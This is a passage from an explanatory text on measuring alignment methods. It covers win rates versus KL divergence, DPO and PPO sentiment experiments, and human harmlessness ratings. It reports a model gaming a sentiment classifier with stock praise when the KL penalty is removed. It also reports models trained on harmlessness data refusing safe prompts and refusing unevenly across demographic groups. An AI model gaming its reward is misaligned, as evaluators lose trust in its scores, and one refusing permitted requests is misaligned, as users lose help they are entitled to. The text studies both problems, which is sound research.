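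An evaluator who measures the win rate but takes the KL from the formula will plot best-of-N too far to the right, making it look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that avoids most of this error by using the baseline's probability of the selected response.

### Sampling both models N times

In a *best-of-N win rate*, both models generate N responses and the judge compares the best from each. This differs from the comparisons so far, where best-of-N was one of the policies under test and its opponent generated a single response. The best-of-N win rate suits a model whose users will see only the best of several answers. Its counterpart for harmlessness tests is the worst-of-N win rate from the previous section, which compares the worst response from each model.

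Let F(u) be the probability that one response from the aligned policy has rank u or lower among the baseline's responses. Balashankar and colleagues give both measures as integrals over u from 0 to 1:

best-of-N win rate = 1 − N ∫ F(u)^N · u^(N−1) du

worst-of-N win rate = N ∫ (1 − F(u))^N · (1 − u)^(N−1) du

In the first expression, N·u^(N−1) is the density of the baseline's best rank, and F(u)^N is the probability that all N of the aligned policy's responses fall below it. The second expression has the corresponding terms for the worst ranks.

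If the aligned policy is best-of-4, then F(u) = u⁴. To measure its best-of-4 win rate, the evaluator runs it four times, which uses 16 baseline draws, and compares the best result with the best of four separate baseline draws. The win rate is 80%, because the highest of the 20 draws is equally likely to be any of them and 16 belong to the policy. The worst-of-4 win rate is 95.3%, because a policy that discards its three weakest draws seldom returns a very poor response.

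These measures can reverse the order of two methods at the same KL divergence from the baseline. Rewind-and-repeat is 0.64 nats from the baseline if 53% of the baseline's responses pass its threshold.

| Policy at 0.64 nats | Ordinary win rate | Best-of-4 win rate | Worst-of-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Rewind-and-repeat | 73.5% | 67.3% | 96.1% |

Best-of-4 is clearly ahead on the first two measures, but rewind-and-repeat is slightly ahead on the third because it never returns anything from the bottom 47%. Rewind-and-repeat is therefore the better method for a harmlessness test with a persistent attacker. Balashankar and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among training rewards: the rewards that are best or nearly best for the ordinary win rate are not the best for the other two measures.

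Their plots show the KL of the trained model alone, so a plot of best-of-4 win rates leaves out the extra distance from the baseline that picking the best of four responses adds for each model.

### Does KL track lost quality?

Comparing methods at equal KL makes sense only if KL is a reasonable guide to what the model has lost. The best evidence that it is comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). *RL's Razor* trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The training used either reinforcement learning or ordinary training on example answers, with many settings of each. A curve based only on KL, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the models had forgotten.

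In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the model's weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model on the labelling closest in KL to the original model among all those that solved the new task, and it forgot less than any other model. This makes it more likely that KL itself matters, at least in the small experiment. The 96% figure is for KL in the opposite direction from the one used in win-rate plots. KL in the same direction as those plots accounted for 93%.

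*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a less consistent pattern in two larger language models. On one dataset, models with a higher KL tended to forget more, but on BioASQ they had often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so this is weak evidence against KL as a predictor of forgetting, but it suggests that the relation varies by task.

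Even if KL predicts forgetting on average, it can miss the changes that matter most for harmlessness, because it measures how much the probabilities have changed, regardless of what the responses contain. Suppose the baseline gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 responses and the aligned policy gives them once in 100. If nothing else changes, the KL is only 0.04 nats. If the aligned policy instead started every response with a polite phrase that the baseline used 1% of the time, the KL would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even though the change is harmless.

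KL can also fail to reflect changes in response length. Gui and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data and compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, a related method. The DPO and IPO models that matched BoNBoN's win rate wrote responses nearly twice as long, but the estimated KL did not reflect this. In one example, which compared models with win rates of about 85%, the prompt asked for a list of dirty words. BoNBoN refused in one short sentence, while the DPO model wrote three sentences about the word "dirty".

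KL is a poor guide here, probably because a large change in response length can add little to it. Suppose the baseline has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping after each word, so that its responses average 50 words. If training lowers that chance to 1 in 100 and changes nothing else, the average doubles to 100 words, but the KL from the baseline is only 0.31 nats. This is less than the increase in KL from best-of-2 to best-of-4, though a reader would notice the extra length at once. Gui and colleagues therefore plot win rate against average length as well as against KL.

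## Controlled sentiment, where a classifier is the judge

Success at writing positive film reviews is much easier to measure than harmlessness. The judge is a classifier that anyone can download and run on thousands of reviews, and it gives the same text the same score every time. Many recent versions of the experiment follow the design in the paper that introduced DPO.

### From review openings to a win rate

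Rafailov and colleagues made their baseline by further training GPT-2-large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on IMDb film reviews so that it wrote in the style of those reviews. The prompts are the first 2 to 8 tokens of real reviews, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The baseline wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and a sentiment classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was positive. Four continuations form six pairs, and in each pair the one with the higher probability counted as preferred.

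PPO needs a reward model, which the researchers fitted to these pairs. DPO trains on the pairs directly. For the preferred continuation y, let a = ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which compares how likely the trained model and the baseline are to write it. Let b be the same quantity for the other continuation. DPO minimises the average of

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b)))

This is the same penalty used to fit a reward model, with βa and βb in place of the two scores. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the other, and a lower β again lets the model move further from the baseline.

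Every 100 training steps, the researchers ran the model on test prompts and recorded its average classifier score and its KL from the baseline. Across 22 training runs, DPO had the highest average score at every KL. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores. That version had no learned reward model, so errors in one can't explain the gap. PPO was probably worse at maximising the same objective.

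Those results are average scores. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, added a win rate. They used a smaller GPT-2 model, with 5,000 prompts for training and 512 for testing, and a different sentiment classifier that both supplied the training reward and decided the wins. The aligned model wins on a prompt if the classifier gives its continuation a higher probability of being positive than the baseline's.

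Their own method, variational best-of-N (vBoN), trains a model to imitate best-of-N, as BoNBoN does. In a simplified form that worked about as well, it maximises

(N − 1) × (average of ln F) − KL

where F is the share of the baseline's continuations to the same prompt that score lower. Only the rank of a continuation matters here. Raising N has the same kind of effect as lowering β.

Amini and colleagues trained models with each method at several strengths, then plotted every model's KL against its win rate in one plot and against its average score in another. A model is on the *Pareto front* of a plot if no other model does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. The table gives each method's share of the models on the front.

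| Method | Win rate and KL | Average score and KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO comes second on win rate and PPO comes second on average score. The shares are a crude measure because they are based on the number of models, not the distances between them. A method that narrowly misses the front at every KL gets 0%, while one with many closely spaced models can make up much of it.

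Best-of-N itself did better than all four. Its win rates in the plot come from the formula N/(N + 1), which holds here because the classifier that selects the continuations also judges them.

### Why DPO and PPO change places

Amini and colleagues suggest that the swap happens because DPO learns from contrasts between pairs. To see how that could work, suppose a test has two prompts. The first already praises the film, and the baseline's scores on it are spread evenly from 0.99 to 1. The second is neutral, and the baseline's scores on it are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

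| | Score on praising prompt | Score on neutral prompt | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 70% |
| Method D | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 80% |

Method P doesn't change the output on the praising prompt, so it wins 50% of the time there, and it wins 90% of the time on the neutral prompt. Method D wins 90% of the time on the praising prompt and 70% on the neutral one. A method that maximises the average score, as PPO does, can gain almost nothing on the praising prompt. DPO learns only which continuation scored higher, so it treats a pair scored 0.998 and 0.997 the same as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1.

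This can't be the whole explanation, because vBoN also learns only from ranks and still makes up half the front on average score. Rafailov and colleagues ran nearly the same test, also plotting average score against KL, but in their plot DPO beat PPO everywhere. Differences in model size, classifier or PPO settings could explain the reversal, so neither result is strong evidence of how the two methods compare in general.

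### Ground truth by stipulation

Rafailov and colleagues call the classifier the "ground truth" reward. They stipulate that, for the experiment, a positive review is whatever the classifier scores as positive. The researcher therefore knows the correct answer for every possible pair, and nobody has to pay raters or deal with their disagreements.

Researchers can also invent raters whose preferences are known. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a majority group cares only about brevity, while a minority's score is 70% sentiment and 30% brevity. With real people, it would be hard to check whether a method had served the minority well, because nobody would know the true weights.

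Rafailov and colleagues still had to choose a classifier, and they moved to a larger one because the default gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. Someone must therefore have compared the default's scores with some other idea of what a positive review is. The evaluation doesn't use that idea, because the classifier's scores count as correct by definition.

The win rate hides *saturation* in the classifier's scores. The classifier is trained on reviews labelled only positive or negative, so its probabilities tend to be close to 1 or 0. When two reviews are both clearly positive, the small difference between their scores may have little to do with which is more positive. Yet if the aligned model scores 0.998 and the baseline 0.997, the aligned model is credited with a full win.

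Averaging preference probabilities instead of counting wins helps only if the scores are on a sensible scale. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) converts the classifier's probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and uses these as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The table compares this with using p directly.

| Scores | Win rate counts | Preference from probabilities | Preference from log-odds |
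|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 and 0.997 | Full win | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | Full win | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | Full win | 69.0% | 98.8% |

With raw probabilities, the simulated rater would prefer a text scored 1 over a text scored 0 only 73% of the time, which is too uncertain for such an obvious case. Log-odds fix that, but they also make the preference for 0.998 over 0.997 stronger than the preference for 0.60 over 0.55, which seems backwards if the third decimal is mostly noise. A simple remedy is to treat scores within, say, 0.01 of each other as a tie.

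Scores also saturate at the bottom of the scale. Amini and colleagues found that the classifier's scores for continuations of a negative prompt bunched at the low end. An aligned model that scores 0.03 there beats a baseline that scores 0.02, although both have written a negative review.

Irony causes a different kind of failure. "I loved every minute I spent looking for the exit" is a complaint, but a classifier that relies on the first four words will label it positive. If training makes such sentences more common, the measured win rate goes up, and this doesn't count as an error when the classifier's label is stipulated to be the true sentiment.

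### Praise that ignores the prompt

A model can also score well by writing the same compliment every time. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 model to continue IMDb reviews, with prompts of up to 64 tokens and continuations of 48. A sentiment classifier gave the reward, and a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. When they removed the penalty, the model produced phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt was about.

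Their figures for PPO show what the penalty prevents. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a separate language model, and lower values usually indicate more natural text. The last two rows are average human ratings.

| Measure | Before training | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's sentiment score | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity | 32.2 | 33.8 | 41.9 |
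| Two-word sequences that occur only once in all the output | 47,620 | 45,158 | 31,181 |
| Human rating of sentiment | 3.10 | 3.58 | 4.36 |
| Human rating of coherence | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.16 |

People also found the stock praise more positive, so the classifier was right about sentiment. But the model lost variety and a connection to the prompt, and the classifier doesn't measure either. A win rate from this classifier would most likely have favoured the model without the penalty.

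The human ratings deserve some caution because the raters agreed only a little more than they would by chance. Three people rated each of 100 texts per method. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.20 for ratings of the two PPO models' texts. An average of 300 ratings can still reveal a difference of 0.78 in sentiment, but the 0.30 difference in coherence is less certain.

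Some researchers add a term to the reward that discourages repetition. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) adds the fraction of distinct words in the continuation, which stops a model from writing "great great great". This doesn't stop a model from reusing a stock phrase across continuations, because a phrase like "I highly recommend this movie to all!" repeats no word and so gets the maximum diversity score. To catch that, an evaluator has to count repetition across continuations, as Ramamurthy and colleagues did.

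### Counting positive continuations

An experiment can also skip the comparison and report the share of continuations that are positive. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the first 8 tokens of IMDb reviews as prompts, regardless of the reviews' sentiment, and had each method try to write 25 positive continuations per prompt. Prompts from negative reviews are harder because the model has to make the review positive without contradicting its opening.

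This protocol needs separate measures of quality, since text can be classified as positive without being readable. In a related test of generating text on a given topic, Kim and colleagues reported perplexity, a grammar score and word variety alongside the success rate. Their method, CriticControl, stayed on topic 89% of the time with a perplexity of 17, compared with 78% and 69 for FUDGE, an earlier method. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 14, so CriticControl reduced fluency only slightly.

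Human raters also compared the two methods directly. For relevance to the topic, they preferred CriticControl 53% of the time and FUDGE 32%, and rated the rest equal, which gives CriticControl a win rate of 60.5% if ties count as half. This direct comparison is the safer evidence, because the 78% came from FUDGE's own paper and so from different raters.

Perplexity can also be misleading, because both fluent and repetitive text can have low perplexity. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) tested beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. It had the lowest perplexity of any method in their toxicity test, which they attributed to repetitive text.

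A model's win rate can rise while its positive rate stays the same. Raising the classifier's score from 0.02 to 0.05 on a hostile prompt counts as a win even though the review still isn't positive, and so does raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 when the review was already positive. The win rate is less sensitive to the mix of prompts because both models get the same ones, whereas the positive rate rises if the evaluator picks friendlier prompts. But only the positive rate measures how often the model writes a positive review, which is its task.

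In *dFlowGRPO*, the share of continuations with the requested sentiment rose from 60.1% to 99.2%. With a judge that scores only success or failure, that is a win rate of 69.5%. A reader used to win rates might call that a modest gain, even though a 99.2% success rate is close to the maximum.

Ahmed and colleagues define one of their measures in two ways, and only the definition in the main text fits their results. They used 600 prompts, half of them from negative reviews, and drew ten continuations for each. A caption defines the measure as the share of prompts for which nine of the ten continuations score above 0.8. The model with no steering gets 95.5% on this measure, but its average score is only 0.57. Under the caption's definition, that average would have to be at least 0.69. In the main text, one good continuation out of ten is enough. A model that writes a clearly positive review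 only 27% of the time would then pass on about 96% of prompts.

Their other measures are easier to interpret. Their steering method raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.93, and the average of the lowest score among the ten from 0.13 to 0.85, with perplexity almost unchanged. The size of its lead over best-of-N is uncertain because best-of-N's average lowest score is 0.71 in the text but 0.15 in the table.

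A comparison can also include a standard of acceptability. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) rescales the classifier's probability to run from −1 to 1, so that anything below 0 is unacceptable, and simulates a reader who may choose either of two continuations or neither. The simulation adds random noise to the two scores and to a fixed score of 0 for "neither", then takes the highest. With standard noise, the reader rejects both continuations about 54% of the time when they score −0.8 and −0.9, whereas an ordinary comparison would record only that one of them won. However, the noise is heavy enough that the reader also rejects two continuations scoring 0.8 and 0.9 about 18% of the time.

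### Judging with a second classifier

Judging with a second classifier reduces the advantage a method gets from exploiting the first one's mistakes, because the second may correctly classify a phrase that the first gets wrong.

Ramamurthy and colleagues trained reward classifiers on different amounts of labelled data and always judged the generated text with a classifier trained on the full set. PPO scored 0.49 with an untrained reward classifier, 0.60 with one trained on 2,000 labelled reviews, and 0.61 with one trained on all 20,000. The weaker 2,000-review classifier therefore produced most of the gain, even when the stronger classifier was the judge. They conclude that improving the reward improves the model. For PPO, the evidence supports this mainly for small amounts of data, because the gain from 2,000 to 20,000 reviews is smaller than the variation between training runs.

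The two classifiers in that test were trained on labels from the same source, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. If IMDb reviewers who write "masterpiece" nearly always mean it sincerely, every classifier trained on IMDb will treat the word as a sign of positive sentiment. A better check would use a judge trained on other text, or a few hundred human ratings. Neither would detect stock praise unless the evaluator also asked about relevance.

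Amini and colleagues used a larger, separate judge when they tested vBoN on summaries, but kept a single classifier for sentiment. A single classifier is reasonable for comparing optimisers, but finding out whether the reviews actually became more positive requires a second judge.

### What small models can show

The experiment is still popular because it takes little compute. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) repeats the DPO design with GPT-2-large, and each training run took between several minutes and about an hour on a modern data-centre chip. A researcher can therefore do the dozens of runs needed for a plot against KL.

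Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, also used GPT-2-large, with 2,048 test prompts. Their method, CAST, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a few of its internal states during generation. CAST matched DPO's average sentiment score at a KL of about 0.0166 per token, compared with DPO's 0.0183. Over a 50-token review, those would add up to 0.83 and 0.92 nats. CAST's lead is slight, and its KL figure is interpolated between measured points.

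The same paper shows that results on sentiment may not carry over to other tasks. On film reviews, the rival methods BiPO and LoReFT did not reach DPO's score at any setting tried. But they did best when Zhang and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model would answer from a supplied document that conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The model gave the document's answer 79% of the time with DPO, up to 83% with CAST, 85% with BiPO and 90% with LoReFT.

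Some papers use larger models. *Doubly Robust Alignment* used a 7-billion-parameter model alongside a 125-million-parameter one, and Zhang and colleagues ran part of their sentiment work on a 14-billion-parameter model. But a larger model doesn't make the task harder. A current chatbot will write a very positive review if asked, so a high positive rate from one is no evidence for the method used to train it.

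Short texts are also easier to classify. In 32 or 48 tokens, one enthusiastic sentence can determine the classifier's judgment. A long answer can be pleasant for three paragraphs and go wrong in the fourth, and good results on short film reviews don't show that a method can prevent this.

Results that don't depend on film reviews should transfer best. If a method is said to get the most reward for a given KL but doesn't do so here, with a known reward and a small model, there is little reason to trust the claim for a large model. Success is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the optimiser works when the reward is correct by definition, which is never the case in harmlessness training.

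## Harmlessness judged by people

Measuring harmlessness requires human judgments, which many evaluators take from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which has a helpful part and a harmless part. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dataset was collected.

### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

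For the harmless part, crowdworkers chatted with a language model and wrote prompts to provoke harmful responses, either by getting help with something like a bank robbery or by getting the model to use toxic language. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the *more* harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The other response became the "preferred" one in the harmlessness data. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest response.

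Bai and colleagues didn't define harm, because they wanted varied data and were content to rely on the crowdworkers' intuitions. When they first decided which workers to keep, only about 20 had produced roughly 80% of the data. They chose among these 20 by the quality of their conversations and did not check how well the workers judged harm.

Crowdworkers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference rating and weighted the rest equally, so the dataset contains no ties. The first and largest batch of harmlessness data has about 42,000 comparisons, typically four per conversation.

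### From choices to Elo scores

To compare two whole models, crowdworkers chatted with both at once, choosing between one response from each at every turn. Bai and colleagues converted the resulting win rates into Elo scores, the scale that chess players use. If one model's score is Δ points above another's, its expected win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. An Elo score therefore contains no more information about the size of each improvement than the win rates used to compute it.

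The crowdworkers' choices were fairly noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Two people who each pick the right response 75% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would agree at about that rate. The figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other, and the sample mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, so agreement on harm alone may differ. Bai and colleagues also suspect the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

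### What the preferred responses contain

In the harmless part, a "preferred" response is often harmful. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred responses, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
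| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Writes nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority |

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and each only once, so another team might get somewhat different proportions. But the labels would have to be very wrong for most of these responses to be acceptable. Crowdworkers preferred the harmful responses only because the alternatives were worse.

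Suppose the preferred responses are the baseline, a judge labels each response only harmful or harmless, and two responses with the same label tie. A policy that never gave a harmful response would beat the 43.7% of preferred responses that are harmful and tie with the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate would be 72%. That is the highest possible score, but a reader might take it for a moderate success.

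The prompts are just as uneven. Some were about violent crimes, while one was about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Others, such as a question about whether time flows only forward, could hardly lead to a harmful response. Every comparison counts equally in the dataset, however severe the harm.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited all 160,800 pairs in a version of the dataset that includes both parts. They had a GPT-4 model label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, the labels gave no reason to prefer either response, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they also found the two responses often hard to tell apart. Crowdworkers would probably have marked many pairs as ties if they had been able to. A reward model trained on the dataset scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. In some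 of these pairs the human label may be wrong, since the GPT-4 model often disagreed with it too, but the two models could be making the same mistake.

### Harmlessness, refusal, politeness and helpfulness

A response is *harmless* if it doesn't do harm itself, for example by abusing the reader, and doesn't help anyone else do harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) makes this easier to check by listing 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime and self-harm. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.

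*Refusal* means declining the request. Most refusals are harmless, but so are most answers to ordinary questions. *Politeness* describes tone, and instructions for making a poison can be polite. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), people rated responses on several qualities, and 20.8% of the responses rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. *Helpfulness* is how well a response does what the user asked, or meets the need behind the request.

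Here is how the definition applies to four pairs of responses:

| Request | Two responses | More harmless | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb | A curt refusal and a courteous one that gives reasons | Neither | The courteous refusal |
| How to build a bomb | A vague answer and one with exact quantities | The vague answer | The exact answer |
| How to hurt a colleague | A refusal and advice on settling the dispute | Neither | The advice |
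| How to kill a frozen computer program | A refusal and the correct command | Neither | The command |

Three of the four pairs are ties on harmlessness. Raters who must pick a winner will choose based on tone, detail or usefulness, and the evaluator will record their choice as a harmlessness win. In the fourth pair, about bomb instructions, one response is less harmful than the other, but both are harmful.

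The definition is hardest to apply to the last pair. Refusing to explain a computer command hurts nobody, but refusing to say which medicines are dangerous together could. Refusals can also do harm when they affect some groups more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small model on the full Anthropic dataset and gave it safe prompts that mentioned different groups of people. It refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that used the word "older". Evaluators can't see this pattern in a single refusal, so they have to measure refusals of harmless requests separately, over many prompts.

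### The evasiveness problem

If the aim is only to avoid harm, "I can't answer that" is close to a perfect response. Models also learn it more easily than a useful answer, because they only have to recognise a harmful request. Some early models from Bai and colleagues gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure.

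Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". This was difficult for the model to learn because they had instructed crowdworkers to always continue the conversation from the more harmful response. The conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and after the first turn they contained few good responses to harmful requests. The model could learn from this data what not to do, but little about what to do instead. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they advised others to have crowdworkers pick the better response.

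The two qualities also conflict in the reward models. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other. A model trained on both kinds of data could handle both, so the conflict is not a reason to give up on either.

Chehbouni and colleagues measured the effect on three small models. They trained one version of each on the helpful data alone and another on the full dataset, then tested both on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to detect exaggerated caution.

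| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpful data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 26.0% |

After training on the helpful data alone, all three models refused only about 0.1% of safe prompts. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can also appear when a model fails to understand. Some of the apparent gain in safety probably comes from such failures, because "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2-large's outputs. One would expect this, since 44.5% of the preferred responses used in training were failures.

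Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset. Half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safer, but part of it may come from poor data. Bai and colleagues had presented the trade-off as a limitation of their own data.

Anthropic changed the instruction later in 2022, in its work on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. It told raters to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. In the table of four pairs, the refusal with reasons and the advice on settling the dispute would then win. The new instruction discourages empty refusals, but it makes a win harder to interpret, because the winning response may be safer or only less evasive. Elo scores collected under the two instructions are therefore not comparable.

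### Safe RLHF and separate questions

Another solution is to ask about harmlessness and helpfulness separately. In Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), crowdworkers first label each response safe or unsafe, then rank the responses once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, and the other gives a full, well-organised answer. The refusal wins on harmlessness and the answer on helpfulness. A single question would force each crowdworker to decide which quality matters more.

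Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when the questions were separate:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% |
| Which response is safer? | 66.53% |
| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% |

Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of them when workers answered separate questions, but fewer than 80% when they answered a single combined question. So some of the disagreement in combined judgments comes from the question itself. Even with separate questions, people still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons. The 70 workers were selected from about 200 applicants and had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time in a test.

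The separate answers make a different kind of training possible. Dai and colleagues fit one reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the *cost model*, to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A cost above 0 means that the response is probably harmful. Training then maximises

average helpfulness reward − λ × average cost

During training, the weight λ rises when the average cost is above a set limit and falls when the responses are safe enough. Training therefore puts little pressure on an already safe model to become more evasive.

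Dai and colleagues compared an adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high fixed weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate ones gave worse results than the adjustable weight. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so they show less about human preferences than the agreement figures do.

### Win rate against harmless rate

The *harmless rate* is the share of responses that raters judge harmless when they assess each one on its own. Dai and colleagues measured both this and human preferences. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the harmless rate had risen from 46.92% to 97.55%. The final model's harmlessness score was 238 Elo points above the original model's, equivalent to a win rate of about 80%.

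If raters had used only the labels and counted equal labels as ties, the win rate would have been 50% plus half the rise in the harmless rate, or about 75%. The other five points or so presumably come from pairs with the same label, where raters still tended to prefer the final model. The 80% figure is approximate because the researchers fitted the Elo scores to comparisons among four models.

Either measure is enough to detect such a large improvement. A current model may start from a much lower rate of unsafe responses. Suppose training reduces that rate from 6% to 2%, and whether one model's response is unsafe doesn't depend on whether the other's is.

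| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Only the aligned model is safe | 98% × 6% = 5.88% |
| Only the baseline is safe | 2% × 94% = 1.88% |
| Both are safe | 98% × 94% = 92.12% |
| Both are unsafe | 2% × 6% = 0.12% |

If equally safe pairs count as ties, each worth half a win, the win rate is 5.88% + ½ × 92.24% = 52%. Training has removed two-thirds of the unsafe responses, yet the win rate is only two points above the neutral 50%. If both models failed on the same prompts rather than independently, more pairs would tie, but the win rate would still be 52%.

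If raters can't choose a tie, the result depends mostly on the 92% of prompts where both responses are safe. The next table shows how the result changes if raters slightly prefer one model's style when the two responses are equally safe.

| Unsafe responses | Aligned model's share of wins in equally safe pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 6% to 2% | 50% | 52.0% |
| Fall from 6% to 2% | 45% | 47.4% |
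| Fall from 6% to 2% | 55% | 56.6% |
| Stay at 6% | 55% | 54.4% |

A much safer model can lose overall if raters find its refusals a little cold. A model that has become more pleasant but no safer can get a higher win rate than one that has removed two-thirds of its unsafe responses without changing its style. This error is systematic, so collecting more ratings doesn't help.

Raters should therefore be able to call a tie, and a report should include each model's harmless rate. Dropping the ties makes the safety difference easier to see, since the aligned model wins 76% of the remaining pairs, but that figure alone doesn't show how rare those pairs are.

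The harmless rate has weaknesses too. It depends on what raters count as harmful, and it counts every failure equally, however severe. If a model's dangerous instructions all became vaguer but stayed harmful, its win rate would rise but its harmless rate wouldn't change. Comparisons are more useful than the harmless rate when a model is often harmful, but less useful when it rarely is.

### Who the raters are

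Both measures depend on whom the evaluator asks. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among White raters and 70% among Black raters.

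Suppose each of these raters compared the chatbot's reply with a refusal that everyone considered safe, and called a tie unless they thought the reply was unsafe. The refusal would win 68% of the time with the White raters and 85% with the Black raters. Both groups would be judging the same responses, so the 17-point difference would come entirely from the choice of raters.

The researchers picked the conversation as an illustration, and the pattern across the whole dataset is less simple. Race alone had no clear effect on the ratings when other characteristics were held constant, but combinations of race and gender mattered. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. These estimates come from small groups, with only 24 East Asian raters of either gender.

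Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but political views and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Women also gave higher average harm scores in *Just a strange pic* (2025), which covers AI-generated images. These gender differences may not hold for other topics, such as weapons.

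In Ali and colleagues' study, people rated the same response differently in 85.3% of cases across all the qualities they were asked about. This figure overstates the disagreement, because even a one-point difference on the five-point scale counted. Krippendorff's alpha is a better guide. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 *within* each of the groups compared, well short of perfect agreement, so balancing the raters by gender or ethnicity would leave much of the disagreement in place. Language models also disagree, though perhaps less. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of them gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from one safety dataset.

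Evaluators often treat disagreement as error and remove it, which can discard real differences of opinion. Dai and colleagues kept only workers who agreed with the researchers. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable after checking each case by hand, and one warning sign was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a response that 40% of people consider dangerous gets the same label as one that nobody considers dangerous. When Ali and colleagues trained models on their ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote.

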